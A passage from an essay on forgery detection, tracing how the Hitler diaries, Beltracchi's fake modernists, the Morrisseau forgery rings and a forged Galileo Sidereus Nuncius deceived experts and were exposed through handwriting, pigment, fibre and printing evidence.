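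Kenneth Rendell, a handwriting expert from Boston, disagreed. In May 1983 he obtained photocopies of a whole diary for 1932, cut out the capital letters, grouped them and compared them with capitals from about a hundred genuine samples. The *E*, *H* and *K* were plainly different, and by the second day he had concluded that the diary was forged. EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax* adds that examiners found the strokes less bold than Hitler's. Rendell had the advantage of starting when much of the press already suspected a forgery, but he also had more text than Hübner and cleaner samples than Hilton, and with that material the method could expose Kujau's forgery.

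*Stern* counted the three reports of 1982 as three confirmations. Hilton's and Frei-Sulzer's reports both depended partly on the same four forgeries, so their agreement added little evidence.

### Warnings about the paper

Henke had told *Stern* that handwriting was not enough, and in July 1982 he sent nine of Heidemann's papers to the federal police for tests of paper and ink. The laboratory was busy with terrorism cases. On 28 March 1983 its expert told Henke and Heidemann that at least one sheet might contain a kind of brightener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. Brighteners, which glow under ultraviolet light, are chemicals that make paper look whiter.

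A second chemist, Arnold Rentz, reported on 22 April, the day *Stern* announced the diaries. He had found no brightener in two blank diary pages, but had found some in a telegram to Mussolini that the same supplier had provided, and he dated the telegram's paper to after 1945. Heidemann said this was because the telegrams had not come from the crash. *Stern* gave journalists Rentz's report on the diary pages but not the one on the telegram.

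The absence of brighteners proved very little, because some mills went on making paper without them after the war. But the forged telegram to Mussolini undermined the handwriting reports, as Harris points out. It even made them evidence against the diaries. The examiners had said that the writer of the Hess page also wrote the telegrams to Horthy and Franco. If those telegrams were also forged, then the better the match, the stronger the case that the Hess page was forged too. Rentz had not tested those two telegrams, so this was not yet proof, but it was a good reason to stop printing.

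### Trevor-Roper's change of mind

Rupert Murdoch's Times Newspapers wanted the British rights and sent the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper to inspect the diaries in a Zurich bank. He had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence and written *The Last Days of Hitler* (1947). *Stern* wrongly told him that chemists had shown the paper to be pre-war and that the magazine knew the officer who had saved the diaries from the wreck. He also believed that *Stern* had spent years checking the contents, but its staff had carefully checked only the Hess volume.

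The amount of material impressed Trevor-Roper most. Besides the diaries, there were letters, notes and signed paintings covering 35 years. He argued in *The Times* on 23 April that a forger might produce a signature or a single document, but would find a whole coherent archive far harder. Oulton had made much the same argument for Ireland's Shakespeare papers, which were all the work of one forger. The diaries also took less work to forge than their number suggested. Harris puts the average volume at about a thousand words, so sixty volumes would make one short book, and Kujau claimed to have written a volume in three hours.

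Trevor-Roper hardly read the entries and, like almost everyone else, relied on others to have checked them. On 19 April he spent an evening with Heidemann, who showed him a photograph and claimed it was a recent one of Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, who had died in 1945. Trevor-Roper decided that Heidemann was unreliable, but reasoned that *Stern*, having employed him for so long, must have checked his stories with special care. The American historian Gerhard Weinberg, whom *Newsweek* had engaged, read Trevor-Roper's article and took his confidence as a strong argument that the diaries were genuine.

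Hugh Trevor-Roper began to doubt the diaries at the opera on the evening of 22 April, while his article was being printed. He remembered a letter of 1908 that Heidemann had shown him, which fitted a published memoir of the young Hitler a little too neatly. He reasoned that a forger would concentrate on the years when Hitler's movements were well documented and add only scattered episodes from earlier. The diaries fitted this pattern, running continuously from 1932 with isolated pieces before that. He could have reasoned this way when he was in Zurich. The diaries' agreement with the published record had looked like support, but a forger working from books would have produced the same agreement.

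Two days later Trevor-Roper questioned Heidemann for more than an hour and heard a third version of how the diaries had reached the West. He read the Hess volume and found it absurdly thin. At *Stern*'s press conference on 25 April, he said he was no longer sure the diaries were genuine, because nothing firmly linked the books to the plane. Weinberg told the same audience that the handwriting reports covered a single diary page, and that no expert on the Nazi period had read the full text.

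### Who had doubted earlier

Heidemann had heard a serious objection as early as 1981, when he read some entries aloud to Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general. They described Hitler's visits to Mohnke's regiment at two barracks. Mohnke said that the regiment had not yet moved into one of them and did not yet have the name the entry used. As far as he knew, Hitler had never visited the other. Heidemann decided that Hitler must have been writing down his plans. Mohnke was relying on memory, but anyone could have checked his claims against military records.

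That same year the publisher learned that one of the "Hitler" poems Kujau had supplied to Stiefel was by the poet Herybert Menzel. A scholar had recognised it after the historian Eberhard Jäckel published some of the poems. Kujau assured the publisher that the poems and the diaries came from different places in East Germany, and the publisher kept buying the diaries.

David Irving, a British writer on Hitler who later became notorious as a Holocaust denier, saw photocopies of an early Kujau diary in December 1982. He noticed misspellings and changes in the writing. At the press conference he asked how Hitler could have written about the July 1944 bomb plot when the explosion had injured his right arm. Within a week he announced that the diaries were genuine after all, partly because the last entries slanted as if the writer had Parkinson's disease.

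Several of Hitler's former staff said that he never had time to keep a diary or never wrote by hand, but this was weaker evidence, since he might have hidden a diary from them. Phillip Knightley of *The Sunday Times* had a better argument, though he hadn't seen a page of the diaries. In 1968 the paper's previous owners had paid for forged Mussolini diaries in which five experts had found nothing wrong. Before Murdoch's papers published anything, Knightley warned in a memorandum that secrecy and haste help a swindler. He also asked which German scholars had seen all the diaries, and none had.

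### The official examination

After the press conference a *Stern* lawyer, who wanted a quick and definite answer, let Henke take away three volumes. The federal police in Wiesbaden and the federal materials-testing institute in Berlin examined them. Like Carter and Pollard, they looked for materials that were too new, and Harris lists what they found:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Paper | A brightener that did not exist before 1955 |
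| Binding of the Hess volume, supposedly from 1941 | Polyester, not made until 1953 |
| Threads on the seals | Viscose and polyester |
| Labels supposedly typed seven years apart | One typewriter, with no wear between them |
| Ink | Four kinds common in West German artists' shops |

All three volumes also contained polyamide 6, a synthetic fibre mass-produced only from 1943. The fibre alone would not have discredited the 1943 volume, but the brightener did. The chemists also measured how much chloride had evaporated from the ink, and concluded that the Hess volume had been written in within the previous two years and the 1943 volume within the previous year. This ruled out real wartime notes in a later binding.

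Kujau took far less trouble than Van Meegeren. He used ordinary school notebooks and stained them with tea. The Gothic initials on one cover read "FH" instead of "AH", and *Stern* printed a photograph of that cover on its front page without noticing the mistake.

Meanwhile Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage read the text separately so that neither would influence the other. They found no corrections, and almost nothing about politics that a newspaper reader of the time would not have known. That was suspicious, but Hitler could have been a dull diarist, so they looked for factual errors. In an entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler urges President Hindenburg not to spare Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman condemned for burning the Reichstag. Reich Chancellery files showed that Hindenburg had refused mercy three days earlier. An entry for June 1934 gives the justice minister a title that did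 not become official until October.

Some officials at the interior ministry still weren't satisfied, so the archivists asked for four more volumes. They used these to identify the forger's main source, a collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations from 1932 to 1945 that Max Domarus had published after the war. The diary repeated Domarus's mistakes, and Hans Booms, the head of the archives, said it had nothing for the days Domarus didn't cover.

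Errors that the diaries share with Domarus are stronger evidence of copying than facts they share. Accurate accounts of the same day will agree because they describe the same events, but two accounts are unlikely to share an error unless one copied the other or both copied a third. Domarus had relied heavily on the Nazi party newspaper, and Hitler could in theory have copied from it too, so only errors that began with Domarus prove that the diarist was writing after the war. The match between the days Domarus covered and the days the diarist chose also suggests this.

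The best-known error concerns a telegram of August 1937 about General von Epp's fifty years in the army. In the diary, Epp congratulates Hitler on the anniversary, but Hitler was only 48 at the time. Harris says that Kujau copied this mistake from Domarus. Henke, who did the checking, says that Domarus had it right and Kujau reversed who congratulated whom. If Henke is right, Kujau misread his source about an event that Hitler could hardly have got wrong.

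The government announced the result on 6 May 1983. Kujau fled to Austria but soon gave himself up, and the police found blank notebooks of the same kind in his house. He confessed on 26 May and claimed that Heidemann had known about the forgery all along. In 1985 a Hamburg court sentenced both men to about four and a half years in prison.

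## Beltracchi's modernists and the false Norval Morrisseaus

Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German painter born in 1951, took more care with his materials than Kujau, who stained school notebooks with tea. Beltracchi worked on old canvases and checked his pigments for anything too modern. He passed off some of his forgeries as missing paintings already listed by title and number in catalogues, whereas van Meegeren had painted to fill a gap that scholars only suspected in Vermeer's work.

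Many works of German modern art are known only by their titles. Galleries in the 1910s and 1920s often printed exhibition lists without illustrations, and many of the works vanished after the Nazis attacked modern art and after its dealers and collectors fled. Scholars kept the titles of missing works in their catalogues of a painter's complete works. A forger could look up such a title, paint something to fit it and offer the result as a rediscovery.

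### A lost Campendonk

Heinrich Campendonk (1889–1957) was a German Expressionist whose art the Nazis condemned as degenerate. In 1920 the dealer Alfred Flechtheim showed some of his pictures in Düsseldorf. The printed list included *Rotes Bild mit Pferden* ("Red Picture with Horses"), dated 1914, as number 11 but did not illustrate it. The standard catalogue of Campendonk's work listed the painting as number 462, with its size, signature and whereabouts unknown.

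In September 2006 Beltracchi's sister-in-law took a red picture with horses to Lempertz, an auction house in Cologne. It was signed "Campendonk 1914". A label on the back of the frame had the words "Sammlung Flechtheim" ("Flechtheim Collection"), a woodcut portrait of a man, and the handwritten title and "Nr. 11". Lempertz put a detail of the picture on the cover of its catalogue and estimated it at €800,000 to €1.2 million. On 29 November a Maltese company, Trasteco, bought it for €2.4 million, or €2.88 million with fees.

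The auction catalogue used style as evidence for the attribution, noting that the painting repeated, with small changes, a couple on a balcony from a Campendonk watercolour that scholars had often published. It also treated the picture's odd symbols as typical of him. But forgers repeat a painter's motifs, as painters themselves do. The catalogue also stated falsely that Flechtheim's list of 1920 illustrated the painting. This was a serious mistake because only an illustration could have shown that the picture for sale was the one Flechtheim had exhibited.

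Lempertz's staff had examined the picture. They wrote to the scholar who had compiled the Campendonk catalogue, but she did not reply. Lempertz later said that Campendonk's son and grandson had also confirmed the attribution, but the buyer did not accept this as established. Even if they had, they were judging by eye, as the staff were. Nobody at Lempertz checked the provenance or had the paint tested.

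### The Jägers collection

Beltracchi's sister-in-law said that the picture had belonged to her grandfather, Werner Jägers. According to a *Der Spiegel* report quoted in Art History News's *Now, lot 32*, the family claimed that Jägers had bought works from Flechtheim and hidden them on his estate in the Eifel hills during the Nazi years. Much of the background was true. Jägers had been a Cologne businessman, and Flechtheim had been a leading dealer who fled Germany in 1933. His flight also gave buyers a reason not to expect complete records.

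To support the story, Beltracchi's wife Helene dressed up as her own grandmother and posed for a photograph in front of several of the forgeries. Beltracchi printed it on old photographic paper. Helene's family resemblance to her grandmother must have helped. But the photograph came from the same family as the paintings, so someone who doubted the paintings had no reason to trust it.

Jägers's age was also a weak point in the story. Lempertz's catalogue said that the owner's family had acquired the picture from Flechtheim in about 1930, when Jägers, who was born in 1912, would have been about eighteen. A buyer could have worked this out, but the catalogue did not name Jägers because the seller had asked Lempertz to leave him out. It referred only to a private collection in France.

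Lempertz said it recognised the Flechtheim label from auction catalogues of 1995, 2003 and 2006. A court later said these earlier appearances did not show that the label was genuine, only that nobody had settled the question. Fritz Stiefel had made a similar mistake when he compared a Hitler diary with other papers from Kujau. In 1995 Lempertz had itself returned a supposed Hans Purrmann with a Flechtheim label, from the same family, because it suspected a forgery. It then sold six other works from the "Jägers collection" without becoming suspicious.

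Even a record that the forger couldn't alter could be a poor test. Flechtheim's list was genuine, but Beltracchi could read it and had made the picture and its label match it. Checking whether Flechtheim had ever used such labels was a better test. According to The Art Newspaper, investigators first became suspicious when they learned that he had never produced these stickers or any others.

Jägers's relatives were another source that Beltracchi could not control. In August 2010 a gallery hired a private investigator to ask them about the collection. Two days later he reported that Jägers had never collected art. Lempertz could probably have learned this in 2006 by spending a tiny fraction of its commission.

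### Titanium white

Within days of the sale, the Geneva gallery that handled the purchase for Trasteco asked for an opinion from the scholar who had not answered Lempertz. She refused to give one until the Doerner Institut, a conservation laboratory in Munich, had examined the picture, which took until March 2008.

The laboratory found titanium white in two layers on the front of the painting. The pigment was in a crystal form called rutile, which manufacturers had produced industrially only since 1937 or 1938. The buyer hired a second specialist, who also found rutile but added that a few artists in contact with researchers had tried the still experimental pigment before 1916. The finding therefore did not rule out a date of 1914, but the painting could be that old only if Campendonk was one of those artists, and there seems to have been no evidence that he was.

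Beltracchi analysed his pigments for titanium white but missed it this time, the British scientist Nicholas Eastaugh said in a lecture reported in The Art Newspaper's *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*. Beltracchi has blamed a tube of zinc white whose label did not mention the titanium in it. The article says the pigment was in a painted sketch on the back of the picture, while the Munich laboratory reported it on the front. They could both be right if he used the same paint on both sides.

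This test would have found nothing if Beltracchi had bought a purer tube of paint. Writing about the picture, Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014) ask how much testing is enough. An examiner might only identify the pigments in two paint samples, or also analyse the binder and take X-rays, as experts did in the 1930s for the trial of Otto Wacker, who had sold fake Van Goghs. Blumenroth and colleagues note that people outside the field know little about what these methods can and can't do. A buyer may hear that a picture has passed laboratory tests without knowing which ones.

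The pigment raised doubts about one picture, and the false labels and the family's story linked it to others. Artdaily's *Swiss-Based Gallery, Artvera's Gallery, Helps Crack Artwork Forgery Ring in Germany* gives much of the credit to Ralph Jentsch, a specialist on Flechtheim's gallery, and Aya Soika, who compiled the catalogue of Max Pechstein's paintings. The article presents the buyer's side, so it may overstate the role of the buyer's gallery. Trasteco filed a criminal complaint in June 2010. That autumn the Berlin state museums' Rathgen-Forschungslabor examined seven paintings that the police had seized. It reported in 2012 that its findings supported the suspicion that they were forgeries.

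Prosecutors accused Beltracchi, his wife, her sister and an accomplice, Otto Schulte-Kellinghaus, of putting up to 47 forgeries on the market. The trial concerned 14, according to DW's *Brushes down*, and the group had collected about €16 million. All four confessed in exchange for lighter sentences. On 27 October 2011 the Cologne court gave Beltracchi six years in prison, Schulte-Kellinghaus five and Helene Beltracchi four. Her sister, who had taken the picture to Lempertz, received a suspended sentence.

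The confessions spared the court a long trial, but also meant that nobody had to trace the other pictures in public. The German gallery association (BVDG) complained about this the following month in *Zum Problem der Kunstfälschungen* (2011). The complaint was justified, because an unidentified forgery can stay in the reference set for its supposed painter. Beltracchi told a news agency in 2021 that he had made about 300 forgeries in the names of more than a hundred artists, and that some still hung in museums he would not name. He now sells pictures under his own name and benefits from the legend, so the number may be too high. But the police had examined only a small part of four decades' work, so it could also be roughly right.

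### Werner Spies and the false Ernsts

Several of the forgeries were attributed to Max Ernst, the German Surrealist. Buyers of Ernst's work wanted the approval of Werner Spies, who edited the catalogue of Ernst's complete works. Spies had known the artist well and had run the national museum of modern art in Paris. He accepted seven of Beltracchi's Ernsts as genuine, including *La Forêt (2)*, a forest scene that was among the 14 pictures at the trial.

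Ernst's way of working may have made this mistake easier. For many of his forests he laid a painted canvas over boards or other rough objects and scraped the paint so that the texture underneath came through, leaving part of the result to chance. A forger who repeats this procedure, instead of copying its results by hand, will get the same kind of accidents. Because the boards produced part of the texture, the surface also showed fewer of the unconscious habits that Morelli looked for.

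Spies argued that an exceptionally skilled forger had deceived him, and that he had given a scholar's opinion, not a guarantee. A French court rejected this in 2013 and ordered him and a dealer to compensate a collector who had bought one of the pictures. An appeal court cleared Spies two years later. It held that a catalogue author who gives an opinion outside a particular sale has no duty to order scientific tests.

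This seems fair to Spies, since few scholars could write such catalogues if every mistaken entry made them liable for millions. But it left a gap in the checking, because dealers and buyers treated Spies's opinion as final, while Spies relied on his eye and on a provenance that came from the forger. As with the false Vermeers, each picture he accepted made the next one easier to accept.

### The auction house in court

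Trasteco also sued Lempertz, and in September 2012 the Cologne regional court ordered the auction house to pay back about €2.1 million on top of what it had already refunded. The judges faulted Lempertz for presenting the attribution as certain without enough evidence, not for failing to see that the picture was false.

The court's reasoning applies to most of the forgeries in this history. The better the forger, the less likely an expert is to detect the forgery by eye. Anyone who consigns a forgery at a price of six figures or more takes a considerable risk, so an auctioneer has to assume the forger is good. The judges added that Lempertz's staff were not fully independent, because their employer earned more if the picture was genuine. They gave little more weight to the opinions of Campendonk's son and grandson, who had no such interest but were also judging subjectively.

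Lempertz argued that the trade ordered laboratory tests only when something looked suspicious. The court rejected this argument because Lempertz had told buyers that the picture was by Campendonk and so needed evidence for that claim, not just an absence of suspicious signs. A test would have cost a few thousand euros, while Lempertz stood to earn at least €256,000 in commission at the low estimate. It could also have skipped the test and written in the catalogue that the attribution rested on art-historical analysis alone.

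The judges could be criticized for putting too much faith in the laboratory, since a forger who had used purer paint would have passed. They partly anticipated this objection. They said that titanium white would have made the picture unlikely to be genuine, but would not have proved it false. They also required testing only for an expensive rediscovery that no known photograph or description could identify.

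The two sides later settled, and the painting went back to Lempertz, which put it up for sale instead of returning it to Beltracchi. He sued to get it, arguing that ownership reverted to him once the original sale had been undone. His claim depends on his having painted the picture, which he once hid. The lower courts rejected the claim, according to *Ексцес продавця* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian law weekly Закон і Бізнес, and in October 2026 the case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Schebitz (2026), in *Beltracchi-Fälschung*, explains that the difficult question is who owns an object after a sale is reversed if the seller never owned it. Lempertz had sold the picture on commission for Beltracchi's sister-in-law, who had no title to it either. Reports of the hearing suggested that Beltracchi's chances were poor.

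### The letters under a false Morrisseau

Beltracchi painted his forgeries himself, and his relatives and an accomplice helped sell them. The people who forged Norval Morrisseau's paintings operated on a much larger scale and also divided the work of painting among themselves.

Morrisseau grew up on a reserve near Lake Nipigon in Ontario and died in 2007 at 75. He founded the Woodland School, a style that shows spirits and stories in bright colours joined by thick black lines. CityNews Toronto's *How a little known government agency helped crack Canada's biggest art fraud* (2026) reports that his 1962 exhibition in Toronto was the first time a contemporary gallery in Canada showed an Indigenous artist's work. Some of his paintings later sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

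The usual material tests help less with an artist as recent as Morrisseau. The forgers started while he was alive and could buy much the same acrylic paint and canvas as he did. Radiocarbon can't date acrylic paint because its binder comes from petroleum, much as Van Meegeren's resin came from coal. A test might still catch a forger who used a pigment from the 1990s in a picture dated 1974, but there are far fewer such slips to look for than in a false Vermeer.

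Unlike Vermeer, Morrisseau was alive to say which paintings were his. In the 2000s his lawyers wrote letters insisting that significant numbers of the paintings on sale in Toronto were not. An artist's word is good evidence but not conclusive, because painters forget works and sometimes disown them. Morrisseau had also struggled with alcohol and had Parkinson's disease, so a seller could say that his memory was unreliable. The fakes stayed on the market for years after he objected.

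In 2020 the Ontario Provincial Police asked for help from the Canadian Conservation Institute, a federal agency with about 65 staff who mostly advise museums. In 2021 one of its analysts, Mylène Choquette, photographed the layers beneath the surface of a disputed painting. Examiners usually look for such layers with infrared light, which passes through many paints but is absorbed by pencil.

Choquette was not surprised to see the outline of an animal-like figure, since artists often sketch a picture before they paint it. But the drawing also had letters all over it. She checked the painting again and found that an *R* lay under a red patch and an *LB* under a light blue one. Somebody had drawn a paint-by-numbers guide on the canvas and then painted over it.

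These letters are instructions. A painter inventing a picture can choose colours as he goes and change his mind. Labelling every patch beforehand settles the colours in advance, which is most useful if someone else is going to fill them in. The finished picture can look the same as one painted without labels, because the paint hides the letters and the black lines cover the edges where the patches meet. An expert comparing the surface with genuine Morrisseaus would see his lines and colours, but could not tell that one person had planned the picture and others had coloured it.

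The letters alone still do not prove forgery. Some European painters of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wrote colour notes in the underdrawings of genuine pictures, sometimes perhaps for assistants. A defender of the painting could say that Morrisseau had helpers too, or that he planned this picture unusually carefully. The best test is to look under paintings that are certainly his. If those have no such code and a large group of disputed pictures does, the code becomes a sign of the workshop that used it. Carter and Pollard used a stray question mark in the same way to connect Wise's pamphlets with one printing house.

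The Morrisseau forgers had little reason to hide the pencil letters under the paint, since no buyer would see them. X-rays had exposed Van Meegeren in a similar way. But a forger who has read about the Morrisseau case could erase the pencil before painting, or draw with something that doesn't show in infrared. Finding nothing suspicious under the paint, like passing a pigment test, is therefore only weak evidence that a painting is authentic.

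### The forgery rings and the verdicts

In March 2023 the police announced charges against eight people and described three overlapping groups. David Voss had run the oldest group, in Thunder Bay in northern Ontario, since 1996. Gary Lamont had started another there in 2002. A third, in southern Ontario, had dealt in pictures from Voss's group since 2008.

According to the facts Voss admitted in court, his group worked as an assembly line in which he drew the outlines and marked the colours with letters, and other people filled them in. This matches what Choquette had found under the paint and answers the suggestion that the letters might have been Morrisseau's own. Her photographs made the confession easier to believe, as the chemists' findings had done for Van Meegeren's.

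Lamont had other people, including Indigenous artists, paint for him. Painters who already knew the Woodland style might not have needed a lettered guide, so the letters that identify Voss's pictures may be missing from Lamont's. Investigators would then have to rely on sales records and witnesses.

Lamont pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence in December 2023. Voss also pleaded guilty and received the same sentence in September 2024.

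A civil court had found the fraud earlier, through the documents. Kevin Hearn, a musician in the band Barenaked Ladies, had paid a Toronto gallery $20,000 in 2005 for a painting called *Spirit Energy of Mother Earth*. He later came to believe it was fake and sued. At the trial in 2018, the judge could not decide whether Morrisseau had painted it, and Hearn lost because he had the burden of proof.

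In 2019 the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision and awarded Hearn $60,000. The gallery's owner had promised a genuine Morrisseau with a valid provenance but supplied a false provenance. That was enough for Hearn to win, even though the trial judge had struggled with who painted the picture and the experts had not settled it. The court could decide the narrower question of provenance from evidence about the picture's past owners.

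The police investigation has removed at least 1,000 fake Morrisseaus from the market, CityNews Toronto reports, and one lawyer estimates that at least 6,000 are still in circulation. Checking that estimate would require examining the paintings, most of which presumably hang in private homes. Their owners have little incentive to send them to a laboratory, because an untested picture can still be sold as a Morrisseau.

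## A forged Galileo that passed laboratory tests

The New York bookseller Richard Lan let scientists test his most valuable book, a copy of Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger"), and they found no sign of forgery. Galileo announced in this short book, published in March 1610, that the Moon has mountains and Jupiter has moons.

Two Italian dealers, one of them Marino Massimo De Caro, had brought Lan the book in 2005. Most copies contain etchings of the Moon, which a printer added in a second step after the text. About a dozen surviving copies have blank spaces instead. In Lan's copy, five ink-wash drawings of the Moon filled those spaces. The title page had the inscription "Io Galileo Galilei f." ("I, Galileo Galilei, made this") and the library stamp of Prince Federico Cesi, who founded the scientific academy that Galileo joined in 1611. The book shared a seventeenth-century Roman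 binding with some later editions of Galileo's works. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Faking Galileo*, Lan paid half a million dollars and thought the book might fetch ten million if the drawings were connected with Galileo. He disclosed nothing about its provenance except that it came from Argentina.

### Bredekamp's attribution

Lan invited Horst Bredekamp, a Berlin art historian who had long studied Galileo, to inspect the book. Bredekamp accepted the signature and recognised Galileo's hand in the drawings, comparing them mainly with a sheet in Florence on which Galileo had painted the Moon in six positions. In Bredekamp (2014), *A Galileo Forgery*, where he and his colleagues later retracted their findings, he recalls being struck by the shadow in a large crater. It consisted of thick, thumb-like horizontal strokes, and one of the Florentine drawings had similar strokes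 that nobody had remarked on before. Morelli had recommended looking for minor habits of this kind.

Bredekamp also saw that the New York drawings were closer to the printed etchings than the Florentine drawings were. He concluded that Galileo had painted them in a proof copy, an early trial printing, as models for the etcher. Black specks on top of the drawings suggested to him that someone had pressed the drawings face down on an inked surface to transfer their main lines to the copper plates. No source from the period describes this technique. Bredekamp published the attribution in 2007 in *Galilei der Künstler* ("Galileo the Artist").

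Drawings that resemble the etchings could also be copies of them. Owen Gingerich, a Harvard astronomer and historian who had seen the book in 2005, argued in a 2009 article that a forger had used both the etchings and the Florentine sheet. On that sheet Galileo had turned one moon sideways to save space. One of the New York moons was sideways too, although there was plenty of room for it. Gingerich also asked how anyone could have assembled a proof copy in advance when the printer had produced the sheets at different times over about six weeks.

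William Shea, a historian of science in Padua, replied that a forger skilled enough to make such a book was unlikely to have misunderstood the sideways moon. Shea was thus treating a mistake in the drawings as evidence that Galileo made them. Marijnissen described much the same error in experts who dismiss their own doubts.

### The tests in Berlin

In 2008 the book went to Berlin, where Bredekamp had assembled specialists in paper, ink, printing and bookbinding. PBS's *Galileo's Moon*, a documentary about the case, describes three days of tests with Germany's federal institute for materials research. The scientists relied largely on X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements without taking a sample. Modern paper, for example, would be expected to contain barium and titanium. They found nothing that conflicted with a date of 1610, and the ink in the drawings seemed to be a brown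 ink common at the time.

Paul Needham, a rare-books librarian at Princeton, studied the printing. In February 2008 he had compared the New York copy with one at Columbia University and noticed that their watermarks differed slightly and that the New York copy had a misprint the printer had corrected in Columbia's. Needham supposed that the printer had made some proofs on leftover paper. He then gathered information on more than eighty copies and found that one page existed in three successive stages of correction. Only the New York copy and four others had the earliest stage. The rarity of its readings made the New York copy seem more authentic to him.

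The paper also varied in thickness from sheet to sheet, contained many lumps of fibre, and had little or none of the gelatin that papermakers normally used to seal the surface. The team decided that the printer had used inferior paper because these were only proofs. In 2011 it published its results in two volumes called *Galileo's O*, which declared the book genuine. One contributor identified the stamp as Cesi's but, as the Los Angeles Review of Books points out, did not compare it with other examples.

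### Wilding's case against the book

Nick Wilding, a historian of science at Georgia State University, received *Galileo's O* for review in the summer of 2011. He started with the stamp, which shows a lynx encircled by an inscription that runs between two lines. In books that libraries had owned for centuries, one of the lines was always broken, but in the New York copy it was whole. If Cesi's librarian had stamped this copy before the stamp was damaged, some of the books in old collections should have had a whole line too, but Wilding found one only in books that had come onto the market since 2005. The surviving inventories of Cesi's library also did not list *Sidereus Nuncius*, though this is weaker evidence because an inventory can be incomplete.

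A false stamp did not prove that the whole book was forged. Wilding told PBS he first suspected that someone had taken a genuine copy without etchings and added the stamp, signature and drawings to raise its price. When he told Needham about his doubts over the stamp, Needham replied that none of his own arguments depended on it.

The title page was harder to explain because it had "pepiodis" where other copies had "periodis". A typesetter could have made that mistake and corrected it after the first proof. But in May 2012 Wilding sent Needham a picture of another copy, which Sotheby's had offered in New York in November 2005 with its moons supplied in facsimile. That copy also had "pepiodis" and, according to Wilding, had also come from De Caro. Needham had written that morning that Lan's book was "absolutely not a forged copy", but he was worried by early afternoon.

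In both copies, the *P* of "Priuilegio" at the bottom of the title page had a small extra stroke at its foot. Wilding found the same stroke in a facsimile published in Pisa in 1964. Needham had already worked out that the publisher made the facsimile by photographing a copy in a Milan observatory. That copy has only a pale flaw in the paper beside the letter. The flaw became a dark line on the facsimile's printing plate, and the retoucher failed to remove it. Like the German *r* that Malone's engraver put into Shakespeare's signature, the stroke is useful evidence because it came from a bad reproduction and was not in the original.

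Needham examined the New York copy again on 18 May and still found no sign that it had been printed from photographic plates. The letters were pressed deep into the paper, as they are when printed with metal type, whereas most facsimiles are flat. Wilding thought that a forger could have used photopolymer plates, which are sheets of light-sensitive plastic. Light shone through a negative hardens the plastic where the letters are, and the printer washes the rest away, leaving raised letters that press into paper much as type does.

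He also saw how to tell the two apart. A piece of metal type has lower edges, called shoulders, that sometimes pick up ink and leave faint marks above or below a line of text. The marks are shallow because the shoulders lie below the face of the letter. If someone photographs such a page and makes a plate from it, the stray marks on the plate are as high as the letters and press into the paper just as deeply. The marks in the New York copy were deep. Needham had reported this before he understood why Wilding was asking, so the theory can hardly have influenced what he saw.

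On 31 May Needham put the book next to Columbia's copy, and after about twenty minutes he was certain that it was a forgery. The most conclusive evidence was a damaged capital *L*. The printer of 1610 had used this one piece of type on three pages, printed one after another. In a true proof copy, the letter might still have been whole on the first of these pages, but not on the other two, because the damage had already appeared in the main printing of the first. In the New York copy the *L* is undamaged on all three pages, as it is in the 1964 facsimile, so whoever prepared the plates had worked from retouched images.

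### De Caro

The other evidence pointing to De Caro came from copies of Galileo's *Compasso*, a very rare 1606 manual for a calculating instrument. Gingerich had inspected three suspicious copies in 2005 and 2006. J. Franklin Mowery, a conservator at the Folger Shakespeare Library in Washington, examined two of them in 2006 and declared them forgeries, probably printed from photopolymer plates. Wilding traced the forged copies to De Caro.

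De Caro had since become director of the Girolamini library in Naples. In the spring of 2012, Italian police discovered that he had been stealing its books on a huge scale, and in March 2013 a court sentenced him to seven years, which he served under house arrest. He admitted to making the false *Sidereus Nuncius*. His past was a good reason to suspect anything he had sold, but the damaged *L* would prove the book a forgery even if he had not confessed and an honest dealer had sold it.

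### The second examination

Bredekamp's team met again in Berlin in October 2012, this time with a genuine copy from Graz for comparison. Some members also went to Padua to examine a forged *Compasso* that Wilding had detected there. They took nine fibre samples from the books, none larger than half a square millimetre.

Debora Mayer, a paper conservator, examined the fibres under a microscope. The Graz paper was made of bast fibres, which come from the stems of plants such as flax. The New York copy's paper was made of cotton linters, the short fuzz left on a cotton seed after the long fibres are removed. Nobody could separate linters from the seed before the nineteenth century. Today they are the most common material for handmade paper, and craft shops sell them. The team suggests that the word "rag" confused the forger, because people now use it for good cotton paper, although the rags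 in seventeenth-century paper were mostly linen.

Nicholas Pickwoad, a specialist in historic bindings who had not worked on *Galileo's O*, found that someone had inserted the forgery into an older volume. The binder of the later Galileo editions had saved time by skipping some of the supports that the thread normally passes around. The *Sidereus Nuncius* was sewn with a different thread, which went around every support. Seventeenth-century binders beat the leaves with a hammer before sewing them, which partly flattened the impression of the type. The later editions showed this flattening, but the *Sidereus Nuncius* did not. The gilding on the edges matched throughout the volume because somebody had trimmed and gilded all the leaves again after inserting the forgery.

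The scientists also repeated the X-ray fluorescence tests and added infrared spectroscopy, which identifies compounds by the infrared light they absorb. Although they now knew the book was a forgery, they could not prove it with these instruments. The paper contained less iron and calcium than the Graz copy, much like some twentieth-century papers, but this was grounds only for suspicion. Since a known forgery could pass the earlier tests, passing them was weak evidence that the book was genuine. Cotton and linen are both mostly cellulose, so a test for chemical elements was unlikely to distinguish them. Oliver Hahn, who led this work, concluded that no analysis of materials can prove an object authentic.

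The fibre test was already available when the book was first examined. Carter and Pollard had used a microscope to expose Wise's pamphlets in 1934. The paper specialists write in Bredekamp's volume that they did not consider taking fibre samples because nobody disputed the paper, and that this was a rational choice at the time. A member of the team gave PBS a different reason, that sampling had not been allowed. Both may be true, but a team that doubted the paper would have had more reason to ask for permission. The usual objection that sampling damages the object is also weak here, because Mayer needed only a speck, whereas Wilding says that radiocarbon dating would have required a square inch of the page.

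### How the checks came to depend on one another

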